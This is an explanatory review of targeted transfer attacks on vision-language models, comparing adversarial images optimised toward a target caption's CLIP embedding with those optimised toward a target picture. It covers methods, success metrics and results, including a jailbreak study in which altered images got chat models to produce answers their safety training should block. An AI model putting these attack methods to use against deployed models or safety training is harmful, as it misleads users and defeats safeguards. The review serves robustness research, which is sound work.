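# Image targets versus caption targets in transfer attacks on vision-language models

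## What is matched in an image-target attack and in a caption-target attack?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image, usually with a question, and answers in text. Examples include captioning systems and chat assistants that accept photographs. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that such a model gives a wrong answer. Often the attacker cannot inspect the internals of the model under attack, called the victim model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on a different model whose weights are public, called the surrogate model, and then gives the altered image to the victim model. Transfer is whatever effect carries over from the surrogate to the victim.

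The usual surrogate is CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that all have the same length. Suppose an attacker wants a chat model to describe a photograph of a bird as a bathroom. The attacker can move the photograph's embedding toward the embedding of a sentence about a bathroom (a caption target) or toward the embedding of a picture of one (an image target). Most published comparisons have favoured image targets, although captions might seem the better choice because the attacker wants a sentence back and CLIP is trained by comparing images with sentences.

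### How CLIP places images and texts in one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, to prevent common subjects from dominating the data. Two networks learn together from these pairs, an image encoder f and a text encoder g. In the small version, ViT-B/32, the image encoder divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of squares and outputs a single vector of 512 numbers for the whole image (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021, *CLIPScore*). The text encoder also outputs 512 numbers.

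Training runs in batches. A batch of N images and N texts allows N² pairings, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong, and each training step raises the similarity of the right ones and lowers that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every step involves more than a billion wrong pairings. For image xᵢ with its text tᵢ, the loss is

−log [ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(tⱼ)/τ) ]

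where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and τ is a learned number that controls how heavily near misses count. A mirror-image term starts from each text and runs over the images, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two.

The dot stands for the dot product, which is found by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Both encoders scale their vectors to length 1. For such vectors, the dot product is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them (*Generative Models*, 2026). It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

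The loss requires a caption to be closer to its own image than the other captions in the batch are, but not to be close in absolute terms, and usually it isn't. Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, measured an average cosine of about 0.22 between images and their own captions, an angle of just under 80 degrees. This is one symptom of the modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of the space. The loss also has no term that compares one image with another. Two photographs of bathrooms presumably end up close together because training pulled both towards similar captions. An image target therefore relies on a similarity that CLIP acquired as a by-product, while a caption target relies on the similarity that its training optimised.

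### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Most later work follows the set-up in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, so they can see all its weights, but only black-box access to the victim, so they can only give it images and questions and read the text it returns. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the victim while making the image. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that repeatedly queries the victim and adjusts the image according to its answers. Those answers provide information that neither an image target nor a caption target supplies, so the results don't bear on the choice between the two.

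An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's answer is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the answer matches a text the attacker chose beforehand. All the attacks compared below are targeted. Targeted attacks are harder. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) found it much easier to push large models into an unrelated answer than into the chosen one.

The perturbation budget limits how much each colour value in the image can change, but not how many values change, and in practice nearly all of them do. Zhao and colleagues set it at 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. They chose 8 because, when they tested budgets between 2 and 64 on one victim model, the effect on the answer levelled off as the budget grew, while the image kept getting visibly worse.

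The standard way to find an alteration within that budget is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the chosen similarity on the surrogate. The attacker then moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the similarity, returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value (the projection), and repeats the process. An older method takes a single large step. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the repeated small steps as much more effective, especially against models hardened by training.

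Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar values. This suggests that other gradient methods won't do much better. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers, so it applies to CLIP only by analogy, but it is consistent with how reliably both attacks raise the similarity they target on the surrogate. The attacks become less reliable when the image is given to another model.

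### The two objectives

Write x for the clean photograph, x_adv for the altered one, c for the target caption and p for the target picture. The caption target is

maximise f(x_adv) · g(c)

and the image target is

maximise f(x_adv) · f(p)

where in both cases no pixel value of x_adv may differ from x by more than the budget. Zhao and colleagues named these MF-it and MF-ii, for matching image-text and image-image features, and the abbreviations have stuck.

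The attacker computes g(c) or f(p) once, before the first step, and the vector then stays fixed. From that point on, the two attacks follow the same procedure. They start from the same photograph, pass it through the same image encoder and use the same budget. The caption-target attack no longer needs the text encoder, and the image-target attack no longer needs whatever generated the picture. Zhao and colleagues point out that the picture can come from a closed commercial service, since the attack never needs the generator's gradients.

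Subtracting one objective from the other isolates the whole difference:

f(x_adv)·f(p) − f(x_adv)·g(c) = f(x_adv)·(f(p) − g(c))

The bracket is far from zero because CLIP gives a caption and a picture of the same scene different embeddings. Zhao and colleagues generated pictures from captions and found an average cosine of 0.313 between picture and caption on ViT-B/32, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 72 degrees. If the two embeddings were the same, the bracket would be zero and the choice of target would not matter.

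Suppose an attack starts with a photograph of a bird and the target caption "a sink and mirror in a corner". The text encoder turns the caption into a vector of 512 numbers, and projected gradient descent changes the photograph's pixels to move its embedding toward that vector. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the average cosine between image and target caption is 0.142 before the attack, about the same as for any unrelated pair, and 0.570 after it, averaged over 50,000 images. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 for ordinary images and captions. By CLIP's measure, the altered bird therefore fits the caption better than a real photograph of a sink and mirror would, and its embedding has probably reached a part of the space where photographs don't normally lie.

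In an image-target attack, the attacker first uses a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion to generate a picture of a bathroom corner from the caption. The picture includes details the caption doesn't specify, such as the colour of the tiles, the shape of the tap, the direction of the light and the height of the camera. The image encoder also responds to some of these details, so the attack moves the bird image's embedding toward that of one particular bathroom. Although the optimisation never used the caption, the average cosine similarity between altered image and caption after the attack was 0.302, slightly below the 0.313 for the generated pictures.

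Both kinds of target have drawbacks. A single image shows only one appearance of a concept, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SGHA-Attack* that this makes an attack sensitive to which image the attacker uses. Captions can include details that an image can't show. Xie and colleagues give the example of a girl taking a tennis lesson to learn how to play. They had a language model cut such captions down to what is visible before using them.

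The generated picture is mainly a convenience. Zhao and colleagues took their captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions, and assigned them at random to clean ImageNet images so that image and caption would be unrelated. They generated pictures instead of using each caption's MS-COCO photograph because a real attacker may choose a sentence without having a photograph to match it. They report comparable results with either kind of picture.

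### From the image encoder to an answer

CLIP itself writes no sentences. A captioning or chat model takes the output of an image encoder, converts it into a form that a language model can read, and lets the language model write the answer. Wang and colleagues describe two common ways of doing the conversion. In LLaVA, an open chat model, a small network called a projector maps the image vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have a query module instead, which holds a fixed set of learned queries and uses them to draw selected information out of the image vectors. The open victims in their experiments have these parts:

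| Victim model | Image encoder | Text module |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 | UViT-H (a diffusion model) |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | FLAN-T5 XXL |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Vicuna-13B |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Vicuna-13B |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Vicuna-13B |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Qwen1.5-72B-Chat |

Every image encoder in the table is a CLIP encoder or closely related to one, so the surrogate's image encoder has a counterpart in each victim. CLIP's text encoder has no counterpart in the chat models, which generate text with a general language model. Both attacks have to act through the victim's image encoder. Even there the match is imperfect, because both objectives change the single global embedding, while many chat models use the patch tokens (one vector for each small square of the image) instead.

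*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to explain when an alteration computed on one encoder should work on another. For a small alteration δ, the change in the victim's loss is approximately the dot product of δ with the victim's gradient. Since the attacker built δ from the surrogate's gradient, the alteration transfers to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Any part of δ that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate uses up budget without affecting the victim. The paper is about attacks that break the match between image and text, but the same reasoning applies to targeted attacks. A very high similarity on the surrogate, such as the 0.570 above, is therefore poor evidence of transfer, since some of it may come from those peculiarities.

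### Three measures of success

The image-caption score is the cosine similarity, on CLIP, between an image and a caption. The figures of 0.142, 0.302 and 0.570 are image-caption scores, given as plain cosines; the metric published by Hessel and colleagues multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread it over a range from 0 to 1. They showed that, on images nobody had tampered with, the score agrees well with human judgements of captions, and better than older measures that need human-written captions for comparison. A caption-target attack maximises this score directly, so a high value shows that the optimisation worked but is almost no help in predicting what a victim will answer.

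The response score is the cosine similarity between the victim's answer and the target caption, computed with a CLIP text encoder. Zhao and colleagues computed it with five CLIP text encoders and averaged the results. Papers tend to call both measures "CLIP score", which can cause confusion because their scales differ. A score of 0.3 is a good match between an image and a caption but a poor one between two sentences. In work on untargeted attacks, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports another variant, the similarity between the victim's answer and the clean image, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

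Response scores are high even without an attack. When Zhao and colleagues showed their victims clean images, the correct answers had nothing to do with the target captions but still scored between 0.39 and 0.46 on average, because a CLIP text encoder does not place two short English descriptions of everyday scenes very far apart. This baseline also varies across encoders, victims and studies. For BLIP-2, it was 0.503 on one of the five encoders and 0.349 on another. For MiniGPT-4, it was 0.417 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 0.315 in Wang and colleagues', where the victims ranged from 0.23 for Gemini-2.0 to 0.45 for BLIP-2. A response score therefore means little unless the clean-image score for the same victim in the same study is subtracted from it.

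The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images for which a judge, human or model, decides that the answer contains the target content. Xie and colleagues proposed a version with GPT-4 as the judge because they found response scores hard to interpret. If the score goes from 40% to 45%, they observe, a reader can't tell whether the answer has moved recognisably closer to the target or only further from the truth. Their judge gives 1 point when the answer matches the target, 0.5 when it matches neither the target nor the original image, and 0 when the attack fails. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, supplement a model judge with a count of matching keywords, to leave less to the judge's discretion.

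Xie and colleagues define their targeted success rate as the average number of points, which includes half a point for each answer that is merely wrong. They separately list the fooling rate, which is the share of images that fooled the victim at all and so counts those answers in full. The share of real hits is therefore twice the targeted rate minus the fooling rate. Their own attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA has a targeted rate of 14.5% and a fooling rate of 28.4%, so it produced the target content for about 0.6% of the images. Wang and colleagues nominally follow the same protocol, but some of their targeted rates are far less than half the fooling rate (18.0% against 72.3% for one attack on UniDiffuser). They evidently count only full hits, so rates from the two papers aren't comparable.

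Success rates give a rough idea of what a rise in the response score means. When Wang and colleagues ran Li and colleagues' attack against BLIP-2, the response score rose from 0.448 on clean images to 0.520, and the judge found the target content in 9.9% of the answers. In Xie and colleagues' test on LLaVA, which had almost no real hits, the score still rose from 0.446 to 0.487. A rise from 0.40 to 0.48 is similarly small, so most of the answers behind it probably don't mention the target.

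The same response score can also correspond to different success rates on different victim models. In Wang and colleagues' results, a score of about 0.63 corresponds to a success rate of 34.8% for one attack on BLIP-2 and 95.6% for another on MiniGPT-4, which has a much lower baseline score.

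## Which target transferred better when the two were compared directly?

Image targets transferred better than caption targets in most published comparisons, often by a clear margin. The two main exceptions are a study that found a tie and another that found the caption target slightly better at changing the answer to a single question. The results also vary a great deal with the surrogate, which in some cases seems to have mattered more than the choice of target.

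### The first test

Zhao and colleagues made the first head-to-head comparison in 2023, with the ImageNet photographs, MS-COCO captions and generated pictures described above. Both attacks had a budget of 8 and ran for 100 steps, each of which could change a colour value by 1. Four of the six victims appear in the table of models above. The other two were BLIP, a captioning model with 224 million parameters, and Img2Prompt, which turns an image into text prompts so that a language model can answer questions about it. Victims that needed a question got "what is the content of this image?" These are the response scores, averaged over five CLIP text encoders:

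| Victim | Clean image | Caption target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

The image target scored higher on all six victim models. Zhao and colleagues were surprised, because the caption target had done far better on the surrogates. They suggested that directly optimising the match between image and text leads to overfitting.

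The image target led on all six victims, but two of them, Img2Prompt and LLaVA, provide almost no evidence either way. Neither target raised the score by more than 0.015 on either model. On LLaVA, the image target led by 0.003, and the caption target scored higher under two of the five text encoders.

The largest gap in the table, on BLIP, is also the least trustworthy. The caption-target scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals on all five text encoders. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the models differ in size, input resolution and clean scores, so somebody probably copied a row by mistake. The numbers fit BLIP-2 better, because they are 0.031 above BLIP-2's clean score, close to the rise of 0.026 for MiniGPT-4, which has the same image encoder. If that is right, the table contains no valid caption-target result for BLIP.

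On the remaining three models, UniDiffuser, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the image target led by 0.044, 0.060 and 0.079. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, an attack with a response score of 0.520 succeeded on 9.9% of images, and another with a score of 0.571 succeeded on 20.8%. Judging by those results, the image target's score of 0.543 on BLIP-2 would correspond to success on roughly one image in seven, and the caption target's 0.483 to success on very few.

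We also don't know how closely the surrogates resembled the victims, because Zhao and colleagues name CLIP and BLIP as surrogates but don't say which they used against each victim. Their examples of CLIP encoders include ViT-B/32, the encoder inside UniDiffuser. If they used it against UniDiffuser, they attacked the victim's own image encoder, which would explain why the caption target clearly worked only on that model. The number of steps may have mattered too. Some of their attacks on LLaVA produced answers that mixed the original content with the target, and they report that running more steps fixed this without a larger perturbation budget.

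### Refining the image with the victim's answers

Zhao and colleagues then took the images they had made with the image target and refined them by querying the victim. They call this step MF-tt, for matching text-text features. The attacker makes 100 noisy copies of the image, submits each to the victim, and measures how close each answer comes to the target caption on a text encoder. Write a(x) for the victim's answer to image x, δₙ for the nth random noise pattern, σ for the strength of the noise and N for the number of copies. The estimated gradient is

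(1/Nσ) Σₙ [ g(a(x + σδₙ))·g(c) − g(a(x))·g(c) ] δₙ

The attacker gives a noise pattern a positive weight if it brings the answer closer to the target and a negative weight if it moves the answer away. The weighted average therefore approximates the direction that moves the answer toward the target. The attacker takes eight such steps, using about 800 queries per image in total.

The refinement raised the response score on every victim, to 0.846 on BLIP, 0.743 on UniDiffuser, 0.791 on Img2Prompt, 0.638 on BLIP-2, 0.542 on LLaVA and 0.614 on MiniGPT-4. The increase on Img2Prompt, from 0.476, shows that an attacker can evidently steer that model's answers within a budget of 8. Both transfer attacks therefore failed on Img2Prompt because the surrogate's gradients were of little use against it.

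Since the attacker learns from the victim model, this is no longer a pure transfer attack. The attack also maximises the same kind of similarity that the response score measures, so the score overstates how well it works.

The step also needs a good starting point. In *InstructTA*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested MF-tt by itself and found almost no effect. On BLIP-2, for example, it raised the response score from 0.303 to 0.306. If none of the noisy copies brings the answer closer to the target, the differences in the formula give no useful direction.

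### A second comparison, with success rates

Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and the same budget and number of steps. Of their five victim models, only UniDiffuser is exactly the same as before. The others are ViECap, a captioning model that prompts the language model GPT-2 with the names of things it recognises in the image; SmallCap, a lightweight captioning model that retrieves text to use as a prompt; and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

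Because their targeted rate includes half points, the table also shows the share of full hits, calculated as before. Each cell lists the result for the caption target first and the image target second.

| Victim | Response score | Targeted rate | Full hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 0.770 / 0.754 | 69.3% / 76.6% | 58.7% / 67.4% |
| SmallCap | 0.558 / 0.658 | 22.1% / 47.1% | 17.4% / 42.0% |
| UniDiffuser | 0.656 / 0.700 | 80.2% / 90.0% | 64.6% / 81.6% |
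| LLaVA-7B | 0.447 / 0.449 | 3.0% / 2.6% | 0.4% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.446 / 0.452 | 2.7% / 3.6% | 0.4% / 0.3% |

The image target produced more full hits than the caption target on all three smaller models, and more than twice as many on SmallCap. On LLaVA-7B the caption target had the higher targeted rate, but almost all of its points were half points for wrong answers. Both attacks hit the target on fewer than one image in a hundred, so the LLaVA results don't show which target transferred better.

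Xie and colleagues evidently took their UniDiffuser response scores from Zhao and colleagues rather than replicating them. All fifteen scores, which cover clean images and both targets on every text encoder, match to three decimals, and a new run would not reproduce them that exactly. The UniDiffuser success rates are new, since the earlier paper had none.

On ViECap, the caption target has the higher response score on all five text encoders, but the image target has the higher success rate. Many of the caption target's misses must have been fairly close to the target by CLIP's measure, even though the judge rejected them. If the misses had scored no better than answers to clean images, which averaged 0.442, the 58.7% of answers that were full hits would have had to score 1.00 to bring the overall average to 0.770. They would have had to repeat the target caption essentially word for word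 every time, which isn't plausible. The close misses may have shared some of the target's words but described a different scene.

Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2 show a milder form of the same pattern. The image target's response score was only 0.008 higher than the caption target's (0.758 against 0.751), but its success rate was 12 points higher. Comparisons based on response scores alone, like the first one, may therefore understate the image target's lead.

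### Attacks on the victim's own image encoder

Three further studies ran both attacks as baselines for their own methods: Wang, Ma and colleagues; Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*; and Wang, Luo and colleagues. The first two used the victim's own image encoder as the surrogate. Wang, Luo and colleagues probably did too, since they list separate settings for surrogates of the same three sizes as their victims' image encoders.

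The attacker knows more here than in a strict black-box attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues call this a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the image encoder but not the language model or the prompts. They consider it realistic because developers often disclose which public encoder they use. Their example is FireLLaVA, a commercial chat model with a customised language model and a standard CLIP encoder.

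All three studies used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 8, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of full hits, again with the caption target first.

| Victim | Wang, Luo and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Wang, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2 / 72.1 | – | – |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 / 82.8 | 60.8 / 69.3 | 40.1 / 41.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7 / 84.0 | 59.9 / 66.3 | 23.3 / 22.3 |
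| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0 / 81.0 | 59.9 / 72.6 | 12.1 / 12.8 |
| LLaVA | 27.6 / 61.0 | 37.6 / 47.3 | 1.8 / 1.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1 / 15.6 | 28.7 / 34.2 | – |
| CogVLM | – | – | 7.1 / 6.3 |
| Otter | – | – | 1.7 / 1.8 |

(CogVLM and Otter are two more open chat models. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested version 1.5 of LLaVA.)

With 1,000 images, chance rarely produces a difference of more than about four percentage points. The image target leads in all eleven comparisons in the first two columns, by between 5.5 and 33.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain its lead. In the third column, no difference is larger than 1.3 points, and each target is ahead on three victims. Over the 6,000 attempts in that column, the caption target had 861 hits and the image target had 856. When Wang, Ma and colleagues reshuffled the questions they put to BLIP-2, both targets had 419 hits out of 1,000.

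The eleven wins are weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would be. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share one image encoder, so an attacker who uses that encoder as the surrogate can give the same altered images to all three. As a result, the three models' success rates for each target are within about three points of one another in Wang, Luo and colleagues' results. It would be safer to count the three models as one test repeated with different language models.

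The surrogate can't explain the tie in the third column, because Cao and colleagues also attacked BLIP-2 through its own encoder and found a lead of 8.5 points for the image target. The target text is a likelier cause. The targets in the first two studies were MS-COCO captions, which are usually one short sentence. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) 1,000 MS-COCO photographs, each with an instruction, and used its responses as targets. Some of the eleven instructions were to write an elaborate or extensively detailed description.

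An image generated from a detailed text can easily leave out part of it. Wang, Ma and colleagues describe a target with two giraffes, a man and a woman, for which Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man. The attack using this picture got LLaVA-1.5 to mention giraffes, but not to describe everyone in the target. A caption target avoids this problem because the woman is still in the text. More detailed targets would also be harder to hit with either method, which fits the lower success rates in this column. None of the three groups varied the level of detail while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation is untested.

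For some victim models, the choice of surrogate mattered much more than the choice of target. In the first test, the caption target raised BLIP-2's response score by 0.031 and the image target raised it by 0.091. In the three studies whose surrogate was, or probably was, BLIP-2's own encoder, the caption target raised the score by 0.26 to 0.30 and the image target by 0.26 to 0.31.

Model size is a poor explanation for the failures on LLaVA, and a mismatch between surrogate and victim is probably a better one. Xie and colleagues concluded from their results that models with more parameters are harder to attack. But Cao and colleagues hit the target on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA in 37.6% of cases with a caption target and 47.3% with an image target. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' results, both targets succeeded more often on the 12-billion-parameter BLIP-2 than on UniDiffuser, which has 1.4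 billion. A matching encoder does not guarantee success either, since Wang, Ma and colleagues had one for LLaVA-1.5 and still hit the target in fewer than 2% of cases with both kinds of target.

The best replication of the first test is on UniDiffuser, where Wang, Luo and colleagues measured response scores of 0.665 for the caption target and 0.697 for the image target. These differ only slightly from the original 0.656 and 0.700, as one would expect from a new run.

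Both attacks were baselines in these papers, and they may look weaker than they are because researchers have little incentive to tune a method they hope to beat. This matters less for the comparison between them, since none of these groups had an obvious reason to favour one baseline over the other. The two attacks also took similar amounts of time. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds to make an adversarial image with a caption target and 2.9 with an image target, not counting the time to generate the target picture. Both attacks distorted the photograph about equally, so greater distortion doesn't explain the image target's advantage. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when an altered image is closer to the original, was 34.0 decibels for the caption target and 34.3 for the image target.

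### Changing one detail

The tests so far tried to change how the victim model interpreted the whole image. Cao and colleagues also tried to change its answer to one question, such as what colour a pedestrian's coat is, without affecting how it interpreted the rest of the scene. They took photographs and questions from GQA, a visual question answering benchmark, and had GPT-4o write a false answer to one question per photograph. They paired that question with a second one about an unrelated part of the image. They kept 1,065 photographs for which every victim had answered both questions correctly before the attack.

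| Victim | False answer given, caption / image target | Unrelated answer still correct, caption / image target |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 70.2% / 64.0% | 70.3% / 72.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 59.4% / 57.7% | 80.3% / 77.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.0% / 57.4% | 70.3% / 66.2% |
| LLaVA | 47.0% / 46.1% | 74.7% / 71.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.2% / 39.3% | 78.4% / 80.7% |

Here the caption target led on all five victims, but only its lead on BLIP-2 is clearly larger than chance would produce. The victims are also not independent, since they answered the same questions and three of them share an encoder. Still, the result differs markedly from the same study's captioning test, in which the image target led on all five by at least 5.5 points. The difference may arise because a short answer is a poor basis for a picture. If the target is a colour, a text-to-image model has to add a scene, and the attack then pulls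 the photograph toward that scene as well. The figures for the unrelated question fit this explanation only loosely, because the caption target preserved more correct answers on three victims and fewer on two.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, got the opposite result in a similar test. They used 300 MS-COCO photographs, and GPT-4o picked a prominent object in each one and named a replacement, such as an apple for a banana. They asked each victim model to describe the image in one sentence and answer three questions about the object. GPT-4o awarded 1 point for a successful substitution, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. The perturbation budget was 16, twice the usual, and the attacks ran for 200 steps on a single surrogate.

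The image target had the higher average in all eight comparisons, which covered four victims and two tasks. Its lead was largest on InternVL, an open chat model, where it scored 0.125 against 0.040 on descriptions and 0.130 against 0.035 on questions. On GPT-4o it led by only 0.039 to 0.028 on descriptions and 0.045 to 0.033 on questions. Both attacks failed on the great majority of images, even with half points included in these averages. Nie and colleagues' own method scored between 0.45 and 0.67 on the same victims when it used several surrogates. It targets vectors computed inside the encoder's last attention block rather than the encoder's output, and uses only the vectors that correspond to the chosen object.

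The two studies differ in their surrogates, budgets, targets and scoring, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the ranking. Cao and colleagues' test is more informative because its success rates are far enough from zero for a real difference to show. It provides decent evidence that the image target loses its advantage on narrow changes, but only weak evidence that the caption target is better.

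### Compressed images and commercial models

All of these success rates depend on the victim model receiving the altered image intact. Zhao and colleagues saved their images in a lossless format because compression could have weakened the effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the image target with JPEG compression at quality 75, and its success rate fell from 72.1% to 51.2% on UniDiffuser, from 82.8% to 12.4% on BLIP-2 and from 61.0% to 11.4% on LLaVA. They did not report results for the caption target under compression, so the two targets could rank differently on compressed images.

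The basic form of the attack has so far had little success against commercial models. Wang, Luo and colleagues tried the image target on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5 with 100 image-caption pairs, using three CLIP encoders together as the surrogate. None of the answers contained the target content at a budget of 8 or 16. Even at 16, the attack caused wrong answers of any kind on only 9% to 19% of the images.

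*DarkLLM* (2026) tests Zhao and colleagues' attack as a baseline on six newer models, with a single CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate. The attack succeeded on 1% of images for GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, and on at most 4% for the other four. Li and colleagues' attack also pulls the image toward a target picture, but matches randomly cropped regions of it. It succeeded on 34% to 66% of images for the same six models.

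## Is it the words or the text encoder that fails?

A picture of a bathroom and a caption about one differ in two ways as targets. The picture shows details that the caption leaves unspecified, and its embedding comes from the image encoder instead of the text encoder. The comparisons above changed both at once, so they don't show whether captions do worse because words describe a scene in too little detail or because the text encoder's output is a poor target for an image. An experimenter can separate the two by printing the caption on a plain background and using that as the target picture.

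### Written words as a picture

Write w for the picture of the words. The difference between the embeddings of the target picture p and the caption c then splits into two parts:

f(p) − g(c) = [f(w) − g(c)] + [f(p) − f(w)]

The first bracket keeps the words and changes the encoder, while the second keeps the encoder and replaces the words with a picture of what they describe. If captions fail because they contain too little information, w should fail too. If the text encoder is the problem, w should do about as well as p.

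The control works only if the image encoder can recognize written words, and CLIP's can to some extent. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) made CLIP misclassify photographs by adding words to them. They found that choosing the words by their CLIP similarity to the photograph also helped the attack against InstructBLIP. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that chat models act on words in a picture more often when the picture's embedding is closer to the text embedding of those words. The words are plainly visible in both papers' attacks, whereas the control uses them only to supply the target embedding, and the altered photograph need not visibly contain them.

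Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) ran this comparison in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which tested whether an altered image could lead a chat model to give answers that its safety training is meant to prevent. They attacked LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open chat model, which understands images less well. The table gives the share of answers that human judges counted as harmful, averaged over eight categories of content.

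| Target | Encoder that supplies the embedding | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of the written words | Image | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of the thing | Image | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | Image | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Encoding the same words with the image encoder instead of the text encoder raised the success rate by 84 percentage points on LLaVA and by 60 on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Replacing the words with a picture of what they describe added nothing on LLaVA and 0.4 points on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The success rate was at most 2% in every category for the caption target, and at least 71% on LLaVA and 46% on LLaMA-Adapter V2 for the three image targets.

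So the words were good enough, and the text encoder may have represented them perfectly well. Hessel and colleagues' results show that its embeddings are good for judging whether a caption fits an ordinary photograph. The failure came from using such an embedding as the target for an image, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to the modality gap.

Reading letters is probably only part of how the control works. Shayegani and colleagues found that words for concrete things made better targets than abstract words, and they suspect this is because CLIP's training data consist mostly of pictures of real objects. If the encoder only transcribed letters, both kinds of word should work equally well. It seems more likely that a picture of a familiar written noun has an embedding somewhat similar to those of pictures of the object itself. If so, the control may work less well for a whole MS-COCO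 sentence, with its verbs and spatial relations, than for the name of a thing.

### How far the result reaches

Each percentage in the table is based on 800 answers but only 16 altered images, two for each category. The experimenters paired every image with two questions and ran each pair 25 times. This repetition makes the percentages precise for those 16 images but much less informative about other images. The small number of images hardly matters for the main contrast, which on LLaVA is 6 successes against 679, but it matters more for the tie between written words and pictures. In individual categories on LLaVA, the words were ahead by as much as 8 points and the picture by as much as 5, so the average could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

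A second, smaller test makes it less likely that pictures have a large hidden advantage. Shayegani and colleagues prompted the victim models to write everyday texts, such as a cover letter, and checked whether the target's content appeared in the output. Written words succeeded in 80% of cases on LLaVA and pictures in 75%. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, the figures were 40% and 36%. The researchers left out the caption target because it had done so badly in the earlier test.

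It is also unclear who judged the answers. The main text describes three volunteers who did not know which target had been used for each answer, while an appendix says that the authors did all the labelling. However, the three judges agreed closely, and bias seems unlikely to explain the gap between a success rate near 85% and one below 1%.

The surrogate was a CLIP image encoder of the kind LLaVA uses, so the altered image passed through much the same network the attacker had computed it on. Poor transfer between encoders can therefore explain little of the caption target's failure on LLaVA. The paper doesn't name the encoder in LLaMA-Adapter V2, but the altered images carried over to it, since the picture targets reached 60%. We can't tell from this design which kind of target would better survive a change of encoder, which is what a strict black-box attack involves.

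A success rate of 0.7% is also unusually low for a caption target on LLaVA, compared with 27.6% in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests and 37.6% in Cao and colleagues'. Several differences might account for this:

- In those studies the victim only had to describe the target scene. Here it had to recognise the content and then answer a question about it, so a vague impression of the target would have counted as a failure.
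- Shayegani and colleagues give no numerical perturbation budget, and the other two groups used 8.
- They minimised the distance between the two embeddings instead of maximising the cosine. The two are equivalent for vectors of length 1, but the paper doesn't say whether the vectors were scaled. If they weren't, any systematic difference in length between image and text embeddings would have put the caption target at a further disadvantage.

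The comparison is good evidence that the encoder matters more than the amount of detail in the target. We can't infer much from it about how much worse caption targets perform in general, particularly since both victim models date from 2023.

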